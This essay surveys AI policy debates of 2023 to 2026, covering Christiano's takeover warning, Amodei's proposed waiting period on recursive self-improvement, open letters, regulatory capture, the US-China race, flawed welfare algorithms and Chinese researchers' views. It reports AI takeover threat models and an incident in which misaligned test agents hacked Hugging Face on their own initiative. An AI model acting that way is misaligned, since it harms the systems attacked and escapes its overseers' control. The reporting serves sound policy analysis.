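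Another objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does, as TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* argues. The safety report partly supports this. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 edition dropped them to focus on risks from the most advanced AI abilities, leaving the broader issues to other bodies such as a United Nations scientific panel. The 2026 edition still covers fraud, cyberattacks and non-consensual intimate images, all of which hurt people now. Incident reports and independent tests would help with these harms as well as with future dangers. Present and future harms compete more seriously for the attention of legislators, who can pass only a few bills.

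### Christiano's warning

On 9 November 2026, in the first of three Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He saw meaningful risk even within six to 12 months. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and previously ran safety work at the US government's main AI agency, but he was speaking only for himself.

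He said the chance would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he expects them to be more careful. He has no quantitative model, and he said that any number is somebody's subjective opinion. In September, according to Infobae, he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%. Many people would call that a high risk, so his language may have changed more than his estimate.

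Christiano was alarmed partly by mathematics, where he thinks AI brought more progress in October than the whole previous decade had. He asks what would happen if machine learning went the same way. Two months before the lectures he gave even odds that AI progress would keep accelerating, and by November he put the chance at about two-thirds, though he had little confidence in the data. Mathematics may be a poor guide, because a computer can check a proof, while AI research requires experiments that use a lot of computing power. Christiano called machine learning "messier", according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), but he noted that companies are investing far more in automating it.

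Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed Hinton's 10% estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as "not grounded on science". Narayanan and Kapoor object that there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate such a figure, but the same objection applies to an estimate close to zero.

Christiano's most practical argument is that companies aren't ready to slow down when it matters. If a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, he thinks its security is weak enough that there is a good chance someone would steal or leak the system or the methods for building it. Its risk assessors also may not notice in time that anything is wrong. He would therefore slow down now and use the time to improve security, alignment and oversight, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.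 This argument doesn't depend on his three-year date, because a company needs time to secure its systems whether the danger is two years away or 20.

Hinton had been saying that AI might overtake human intelligence within 10 years, and he called Christiano's estimate of 18 months "terrifying". He was scheduled to brief the 27 leaders of the European Union in Dublin that Friday. According to Freedom Bunker, the leaders had come mainly to discuss catching up with the United States and China.

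### What signatories asked for

Researchers have made the precautionary case in a series of open letters and statements since 2023. Their requests differ a good deal, as does Amodei's later proposal:

| Proposal | What would stop or slow down | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time | At least six months |
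| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nothing specific: signatories wanted the world to treat extinction risk from AI as a priority | No period given |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely, and the public strongly supports it |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing immediately: signatories wanted tools for slowing automated AI development | Whenever a slowdown becomes necessary |
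| Amodei's proposal, November 2026 | Use of a new frontier model to help build its successor | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency extends it |

Bengio and Russell signed the pause letter organized by the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, but no leading company paused. Amodei still thinks the idea "made little sense back then", because the models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He writes that using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair reply to people who wanted the time for research, but a weaker one to those who wanted it for legislation. Amodei himself complains that lawmakers are far slower than AI, and a pause could have given them a head start.

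The extinction statement was a single sentence that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it alongside the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They could agree partly because signing committed nobody to a policy. The 2025 superintelligence statement was much more demanding, and Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed that too. Russell described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. Such a requirement shifts the burden of proof to the developers.

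*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from people inside the companies, came out a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, when the software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote about it. They included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories wanted Washington to back joint work between countries on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary, so someone who thought AI development was going at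 the right speed could have signed the letter. Some news reports nonetheless described it as a call to slow down.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI endorsed the letter and expected the need for pacing to arise "at some point in the future". By September, Amodei thought pacing was already needed.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei gave two reasons for changing course. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He had also seen from the Hugging Face hack what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His September plan started with independent evaluators working inside each company, followed by coordination among democracies and then with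 authoritarian governments.

On 30 November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for US legislation. It would require companies to assess the risks of advanced models before training them or using them internally. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Evaluators with the same access as employees would work inside the companies. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), developers would also have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

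The most distinctive of the five principles is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, so that people could study it first. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exception for safety work.

If training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations of models a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six. Training a frontier model now takes months, so the rule would add only modestly to the time between generations. It would matter much more if AI shortened the rest of the process to weeks. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

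Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, objects that companies could still accelerate dramatically under these rules. Four generations a year would indeed be very fast if each were much better than the last. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, raise the more basic objection that nobody knows how to determine reliably what dangers a model might pose, so a regulator reviewing models one at a time could end up approving dangerous work. Bengio and colleagues describe the same testing problem, and Amodei's plan relies heavily on tests.

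Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further and ban superintelligence. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes developers can make AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei never explains this belief. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this, but he doesn't say what would change its mind.

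### Do the companies gain from strict rules?

*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry gets the government to write rules that serve the industry. In October 2025, David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and he has repeated the accusation since. He argues that audits and tests are fixed costs. If compliance cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, and a start-up with $10 million would spend all of it. Sacks also says the rules would be unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

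Sacks's objection is weaker against Amodei's waiting period, as it is against reporting duties for the biggest developers, because the waiting period would apply to frontier models, which small companies don't build. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would vary audit requirements by a company's revenue and resources. Exempting small companies would weaken Sacks's argument but leave gaps, because people can download smaller models and strip out their safeguards.

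Sacks made a different argument in September. He told Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that their companies already lead the field and should slow down if their unreleased models are frightening. "But stop pretending you need anyone else's permission," he wrote in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He thought the risk of lawsuits and lost customers already gave them reason to be careful.

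Anthropic has since slowed down a little on its own, delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Google meanwhile released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a large part of a lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the standard term for this situation: each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but loses ground if it does so alone. This is the main reason to want a law. Lawsuits can't replace one, because courts can award damages only after the harm, and no company could pay for the worst outcomes. Amodei wants to keep liability alongside regulation.

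Commercial motives are still a reason for suspicion. Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that it was also ahead of its competitors then. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thinks the company's leaders are sincere.

Their lobbying is better evidence than their character. According to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a policy group, Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. If he is right, Anthropic has lobbied for weaker rules than Amodei's essays recommend, which is the opposite of what Sacks alleges. Either account is a reason to keep companies from drafting the law, but not to reject precaution itself, which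 university researchers such as Russell advocated before Anthropic existed.

### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

In August 2026 Sacks compared a proposed body that would test models before release to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that "China's gonna win if we do this", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He also thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".

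Amodei shares the concern about China but thinks the United States has time for some caution. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A complete halt of 90 days would use up between a quarter and a half of that lead. His waiting period would use up less, because staff could keep designing the next model with help from older ones, but the loss would recur with each generation. He therefore combines the waiting period with tighter export controls on advanced chips, which are meant to slow China down as well.

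Those controls make an agreement harder to reach. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The two governments have nevertheless set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, though this falls far short of a limit that each side could check the other was keeping.

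Christiano's point about security complicates the idea of a race, because a country can't keep its advantage if a rival can steal its finished model. Six weeks spent on security could therefore protect more of the American lead than would be lost to the delay.

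## The case for strict rules because today's systems are unreliable

LeCun thinks today's AI is too limited to justify alarm. Other researchers agree that it is immature and want stricter rules for that reason. They argue that a system shouldn't help decide who gets welfare, a job or a visa if it makes serious errors, treats some groups worse than others and can't explain its results. The best known in the United States are Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Zhang Bo in China and a group of scientists in Europe make versions of this argument.

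### Errors in systems already in use

Michigan's MIDAS software falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, a father of two, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) begin *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* with his case. They complain that even critics of AI tend to assume that it works and go straight to asking whether it is fair or too powerful. A product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms, and it shouldn't be on the market.

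Raji and colleagues sorted 283 failures from 2012 to 2021 by cause. Many came from careless engineering. Idaho, for example, used a formula to limit Medicaid support for people with disabilities and refused to explain it when some of them lost much of their support. A court forced the state to disclose the formula. Its developers had discarded two-thirds of their records because of errors and built the formula on the rest. Officials who heard appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the result.

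In other cases no amount of engineering would have helped. Software can't tell from a face whether someone is a criminal. Software that predicts crime would need accurate records of where and when crimes happen, but police records also reflect where officers patrol and which victims come forward. A more capable model can't recover information that nobody collected, so this part of the argument holds however fast AI improves. The collection shows how AI fails but not how often, because Raji and colleagues picked cases where it had failed.

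Bender's best-known argument, as put to a medical audience, is that language models learn from the form of language alone, so they can imitate how people write without understanding what the words mean. Raji and colleagues describe a case in which someone asked Google what to do during a seizure, and its language model returned advice on what not to do. Whether models understand anything is still in dispute, but the case for strict rules doesn't depend on the answer. The slow gains in reliability that Narayanan's team measured support that case more directly.

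### Labour, data and power

In March 2023 Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered the pause letter in a statement published by DAIR (2023). They accused AI companies of exploiting workers and of "massive data theft" from people such as artists. Some of the workers who filter disturbing material out of AI systems develop post-traumatic stress. They also warned that synthetic media pollute public information and that a few companies are gathering too much power.

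These complaints would remain even if AI were reliable. An artist whose work a company took without asking is no better off if the resulting model draws well, and a model that works perfectly could make its owner even more powerful. Progress in AI therefore addresses only some of the arguments for strict rules.

The four researchers object to descriptions of AI as a powerful digital mind, partly because such language hides the people who build and sell it. They want the law to hold builders accountable for what their systems produce. Companies would have to label synthetic media and disclose their training data and model designs. The people most affected, including migrants, gig workers and artists, would have a say in the rules.

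The charge of theft implies that companies should get consent before they train on someone's work. Disclosure is a more modest demand, but consent depends on it, since artists can't refuse a use they don't know about.

### Rules for products instead of thresholds for models

Raji and colleagues think existing law could deal with many failures. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without proving that the seller meant to deceive. Someone injured by a defective product can sue its maker even if they never bought it, which would help welfare claimants, who don't choose the software that assesses them. However, no product liability case over defective software had produced a verdict by 2022, partly because courts hadn't settled whether software counts as a product. Raji and colleagues also recommend audits and certification, but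 warn that companies rarely publish the results of their own audits.

All these rules apply to a product because of what it does or what its seller promises, whereas a threshold for frontier models depends on a model's size or ability. MIDAS would have fallen far below any such threshold. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the California bill aimed at the largest models, he argued that smaller, specialized models could be just as disruptive.

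Product rules also have gaps. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were being tested inside OpenAI, so a rule that applies only once a product is on sale would not have covered them. Hugging Face might have been able to sue, but only after the break-in.

Ng also wants governments to regulate uses of AI instead of the technology. He differs from Gebru and Bender mainly in that he would let companies do more before they have shown that a product works, and would largely leave model developers alone.

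### One welfare algorithm, three positions

Amsterdam tried to build a fair system for finding incorrect welfare applications. Its officials knew the risks. Over six years, the Dutch authorities had used an algorithm to help identify childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, a scandal that brought down the national government in 2021. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), written by journalists who obtained the Amsterdam model, describes the city's attempt.

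Under the city's existing process, caseworkers chose which applications to investigate, and more than half of the investigations found nothing wrong. The new system, Smart Check, would use 15 facts about an applicant, such as their assets and past benefits, to calculate a risk score. Its developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations. They left out gender, nationality and age, and chose a type of model that lets people trace a score back to the facts behind it. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

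Officials also had to decide what "fair" meant. They wanted honest applicants from every group to face the same chance of a wrongful investigation. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, with 100 incorrect applications in one group and 50 in the other. The model flags 80% of the incorrect applications and 10% of the correct ones in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect applications flagged | 80 of 100 | 40 of 50 |
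| Correct applications flagged | 90 of 900 | 95 of 950 |
| Share of flags that are right | 47% | 30% |

This model is fair by the city's standard, but its flags are much less likely to be correct for people in group B. Unless the model makes no mistakes, making its flags equally reliable would mean flagging honest applicants, or dishonest ones, at different rates in the two groups. The example also shows that when few applications contain errors, a model that looks accurate can still send investigators mostly to innocent people. A council of welfare recipients and advocates told the city to abandon Smart Check, partly because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

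In its first test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It could pick up such a pattern without data on nationality, because other facts about applicants can be linked to it. The developers changed the weight given to different past cases in training, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants disappeared. The city then tried the model on real applications, but some biases remained, including one against women, and the city scrapped the model, the Pulitzer Center reports.

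Someone who puts opportunity first could defend the experiment because the old process harassed innocent people, and the city could stop the trial at any time and did so when the results were bad. Narayanan and Kapoor ask for much the same controls, including audits before and during use. But Narayanan popularized the term "snake oil" for AI products that can't do what their sellers claim, so he might not have approved of software that predicts fraud.

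The proposals from Bengio, Hinton and Amodei address more capable systems and would not have covered Smart Check. None of them would call a small scoring model an existential risk, but its failure resembles the one they fear. The city wanted to find incorrect applications fairly, but the model learned to reproduce the results of past investigations, including any mistakes investigators had made. It then passed a test and failed in use. If that can happen with a model that uses 15 facts and that people can inspect, passing a test is weak evidence that a frontier model is safe.

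Supporters of strict rules think Amsterdam should have had to show that its welfare fraud system worked before using it on real applicants. Amnesty International and some welfare recipients think public bodies shouldn't use AI for such decisions at all, while the Dutch group Algorithm Audit would allow it under strict conditions. Amsterdam had consulted experts, tested for bias and asked the people affected, but overruled those people when they objected. If such a careful project failed, careless ones will do worse. Rotterdam never checked whether its own fraud model singled out vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency never audited its model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. These omissions are a good argument for making audits compulsory.

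The case for a ban is weaker, because abandoning the algorithm left the caseworkers in charge. The city tested them too and found they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. A law that requires tests of software but not of the officials it would replace could leave the more harmful of the two in place. However, a faulty algorithm can do more damage than one biased official because it scores everyone who applies.

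Britain's welfare department is testing a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Researchers found that only 21% of reviews turn up payment errors, which is a reason both to select claims better and to worry about the people selected. The department promises that staff will make the final decisions, but Idaho's experience shows that this does little to protect claimants if staff don't feel able to overrule the software. Some of the model's criteria will also stay secret, so claimants will find it harder to challenge their selection.

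### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023, DAIR's statement complained that the pause letter ignored existing harms and drew attention to imaginary ones, and a *Nature* editorial made a similar complaint. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply, asked why people shouldn't care about both. Raji and colleagues had already called fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature", because those fears presuppose that AI works. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) still held that none of the developments that must precede superintelligence had appeared. That claim is hard to maintain after a year in which AI agents hacked a company on their own initiative and AI sped up AI research.

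Part of this dispute is about how large the danger is. Any attention to extinction is wasted if it is close to impossible, but if the chance is even a few percent, people who discuss it are not being distracted from the real problem. Researchers can test separately whether attention to one danger reduces attention to the other.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or jobs. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that participants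 remained more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe throughout. AI researchers seem to have similar priorities. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only about 3% of those in the UCL survey named existential risk as their main worry.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. They tested how ordinary readers respond to a few headlines, not the effect of years of campaigning on people who set budgets or write laws. News coverage doesn't settle the question either, although *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) found that existential risk made up only a small part of reporting on AI's dangers in 27 countries.

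Swoboda and colleagues looked at what politicians and funders did. In 2023, as warnings of extinction spread, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that also dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. Governor Newsom vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk but signed several on deepfakes and other fake content. Funders continued to support organizations that work on AI ethics. One of the authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter, but anyone can check these examples.

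Later events in Washington fit even less well with the charge that worry about extinction distracts from present harms. The Pulitzer Center reports that the Trump administration withdrew Biden's blueprint for an AI bill of rights and stopped considering fairness in national technology policy. Trump dismisses the danger of extinction, so fear of it can hardly explain why he retreated from protections against present harms.

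The charge is more plausible for bodies set up to deal with AI safety. Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit emphasized existential risk, and the *International AI Safety Report* later dropped bias and privacy. Swoboda and colleagues defend the summit's focus by comparing it to climate summits, which deal with global warming and leave local air pollution to others. That defence works only if others do take up the problems the summit leaves out. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) warns that if "safety" comes to mean preventing catastrophe, governments will leave experts on present harms out of their discussions. Companies could also talk about safety while resisting effective rules.

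Researchers have split into safety and ethics camps. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 conference papers on AI safety or ethics from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp. But 2,959 of the papers were purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety, so safety research had not crowded ethics out of these conferences. That balance depends partly on which conferences they chose, and it is weak evidence of who gets money or access to ministers.

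### Rules that serve both concerns

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) argues that the split rests on too narrow an idea of safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data. Others covered attacks that fool a model, poor monitoring, and machines that do damage while learning by trial and error. Solving these familiar engineering problems would help with existing systems as well as more capable ones.

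Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh object to treating existential risk as the whole of AI safety, though they don't dismiss the risk itself. They object because this framing may drive away researchers with other motives and make people who doubt the forecasts resist useful precautions. Their review shows that much useful safety work required no view about extinction. It doesn't show what most safety researchers work on now, because the search ended in November 2023 and included the word "robust" and its variations, which brought in many papers on noisy data.

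Some laws can reduce both present harms and long-run risks. Independent auditors need access to a system and the right to publish what they find, whether they are looking for bias in a welfare model or for dangerous abilities in a frontier one. Liability gives developers a reason to prevent both kinds of harm. Present harms may also make later disasters more likely, as *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues. For example, a government will find it harder to manage a crisis if it has lost public trust by falsely accusing people of fraud, or if its citizens can't tell real news from fake.

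Some trade-offs between present harms and long-run risk remain. Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing bias from training data may not reduce existential risk. Auditors also have limited time, and someone who can measure how often a welfare model flags innocent people may be unable to tell whether a frontier model could help make a biological weapon.

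## What researchers in China say

Zhang Bo, who helped found the AI research group at Tsinghua University in 1978, was calling for tighter control of unreliable AI before ChatGPT appeared. In a 2022 speech he said that people had already lost control of robots while the machines were still rudimentary, though they had expected this to happen only when machines approached human intelligence. Several directors of Chinese research institutes doubt that language models can lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by themselves, yet the founders of some of China's best-known AI companies have made AGI their goal. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, warns that AI could wipe people out.

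### Rudimentary machines, stronger shields and the 45° law

The Substack essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* compares Zhang with Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen, who lead major laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai. It draws mainly on Chinese-language speeches and articles.

Zhang divides AI into generations. Early expert systems followed written rules and were too rigid. Today's systems learn from data, and he considers them fragile, hard to control and hard to explain. He wants a third generation that combines knowledge with data. When he says that people have lost control, he seems to mean only that they can't make neural networks behave dependably. This is a milder sense than Bengio and colleagues give the phrase, and it can apply to a system with no goals of its own.

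Zhang wants laws and public scrutiny to deal with deliberate misuse, and thorough testing and supervision from research through to everyday use to prevent accidents. In 2022 he already regarded deepfake fraud as a serious danger but dismissed the idea that people would use AI to create weapons. His view on weapons now looks weaker, since several companies could not rule out such use by 2025. Zhang also thinks intelligence and control conflict, because an intelligent machine needs some freedom to act. He is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress these problems.

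Huang chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit laboratory that built some of China's first large language models. In 2015 he wrote that nothing fundamental prevented people from building a "superbrain" that surpassed the human brain. He has consistently expected AGI around 2045. In 2024 he predicted that within 20 years AI would be able to do anything people can do, and do it far faster.

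Huang signed the 2023 pause letter, although he expects AGI to take two decades. In a mid-2025 interview he argued differently, saying that people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. He gave no sign of regretting his signature. A pause could give people time to build those defenses, which would make the two positions compatible, but he doesn't appear to have made that argument. His proposal resembles the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and it raises the same question of who will build the defenses. Huang has called for investing as much in dealing with risks as in development, but he doubts this will happen. BAAI itself has not produced much safety research.

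His technical proposals are also thin. In a 2021 paper, Huang and six colleagues traced the danger from AGI to models that people can't interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". They suggested using evolutionary algorithms, which improve a system by varying it and keeping the best versions, to give AI human values. But they called this extremely difficult and concluded that only emulating the whole human brain would work.

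Zhou, who directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States. His "45° law" holds that safety should improve as fast as capability. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, balanced progress follows a 45-degree line. If capability rises from 10 to 30 while safety rises from 10 to 15, the line climbs at only about 14 degrees. Taken literally, the law would require a developer in that position to hold capability back until safety caught up.

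Safety has no agreed unit. If one researcher recorded a gain of 20 points in capability and 5 in safety, another could score safety on a scale with numbers four times as large and record a gain of 20 in both, exactly on the 45-degree line. The law therefore expresses a priority, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether a company has complied.

Zhou and his colleagues have tried to define what the safety work should include. They rank techniques from basic training that makes a system behave roughly as intended, through methods that let people intervene in it, to methods that let it reflect on its own values. The Substack essay calls some of this arbitrary, because the ranking separates techniques that work in similar ways and lists research goals as if they were finished tools. But Zhou's laboratory does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities, so he has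 committed resources to his law.

### Doubts about language models

In January 2025 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a study of Chinese scientists who doubt that language models will lead to general AI. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared government plans and scientists' public statements with research papers. They searched for papers from 2021 onwards, mainly by Chinese authors, that mentioned both general AI and language models. They found 78, discarded 15 as off topic and highlighted 24 that tackled weaknesses of language models.

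The scientists they quote include some of the most senior in the country:

| Scientist | Objection | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tang Jie, Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu | Making models larger does not guarantee general AI | Embodiment, meaning that AI acts in the world and learns from it, and ideas from the human brain |
| Zhang Ya-Qin, Tsinghua University, formerly president of Baidu | Models waste computing power and don't truly understand the physical world | Combine them with physical principles and structured knowledge |
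| Huang Tiejun, BAAI | Static data is not enough | Add embodiment, live data from several senses and brain-inspired systems |
| Xu Bo and Pu Muming, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Artificial networks lack the brain's varied neurons and modular structure | Learning rules closer to biology, and interaction with the environment |
| Zhu Songchun, Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence | Models lack a cognitive architecture and reason poorly about causes and mathematics | A system that sets its own tasks and follows built-in values |
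| Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Truly beneficial AI must mirror the brain's structure and its evolution | Spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in timed pulses |

Most of these researchers would keep language models and add something to them. Tang, for example, thinks larger models will continue to bring gains for a long time. Zhu is much more dismissive, comparing China's progress with language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the Moon. Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive now at Peking University, also believes the current route can't produce real intelligence.

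The papers are weaker evidence than the quotations that these researchers are looking for alternatives to language models. Several of the 24 describe better ways to prompt or fine-tune language models, which someone who believed in the models would also work on. Tang wrote one with Yang Zhilin about steering the text that models generate, and Yang now runs Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi language models. Hannas and colleagues also didn't count scientists who disagree with the critics, so their study shows that influential people have these doubts but not how common the doubts are.

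Some of the critics have a stake in alternatives to language models. Zhu founded his institute on the premise that language models are a dead end, and Zeng is building a rival system. Part of their criticism is also out of date. Zhu thought language models couldn't lead to general AI partly because they were weak at mathematical reasoning, but one has since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Zhang Ya-Qin's complaint about the physical world, which LeCun shares, is harder to test with proofs.

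Hannas and colleagues think China may gain an advantage because its government supports several routes to general AI, while American companies have focused on one. A 2023 plan from Beijing's city government called for "new paths" to general AI, including embodied and brain-inspired systems. But four of the five items in the relevant part of the plan concerned large models. A later report by CSET describes a test of embodied AI in Wuhan, with a nationwide rollout planned.

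Another group of Chinese sceptics cares less about the route to AGI than about whether AI is worth the money. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) quotes Mei Hong, a computer scientist at Peking University, who complains that people exaggerate isolated successes and promise too much. Wu Xiaoying, an economist at the same university, compares AI to the Solow paradox, the economist Robert Solow's remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

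These doubts have persisted through a year of rapid progress. In autumn 2026, the scholar Jiang Yuhao argued in a Chinese policy journal that productivity gains were still concentrated among software developers and data-centre operators, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). He also cited Polanyi's paradox, the idea that people know more than they can put into words, to argue that AI can handle only repetitive work that someone can spell out. That objection applies better to software built from written rules than to systems that learn from examples. His point about productivity is stronger and close to Narayanan's.

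Many of these sceptics want a more selective industrial policy. Tan Tieniu, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warns that provinces are duplicating one another's AI projects and could end up with spare capacity and bad debts. In July 2025 President Xi Jinping asked officials whether every province should be developing AI, computing power and electric vehicles. An American researcher with the same doubts about AI's usefulness might oppose early regulation or demand proof that a product works. Chinese sceptics also use these doubts to argue against wasting public money.

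### Companies that want AGI

Chinese AI companies now seem to take the prospect of AGI seriously, although several experts long insisted that China was not "AGI-pilled", slang for taking that prospect seriously, according to Thompson (2026) in *How China Thinks About AI*. In January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next. The speakers included Tang and Yang, as well as the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models and Yao Shunyu, a leading Tencent researcher who had come from OpenAI, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reported that by June, DeepSeek hoped to at least double the size of every department to become a "driving force" in developing AGI, and Zhipu planned to spend money from its stock-market listing on the same goal.

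Official language has changed too, but this is easy to miss in translation because the Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. When it appeared in government documents in 2017, readers could safely assume it meant general-purpose AI. China's latest Five-Year Plan lists it separately from general-purpose large models, so ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* takes it to mean AGI there.

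According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese laboratories tend to define AGI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. A company can pursue that goal without expecting superintelligence to follow. On LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, jacquesthibs's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) gives the impression that Chinese companies have started to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If that is right, their researchers could expect enormous economic effects and still find talk of extinction far-fetched.

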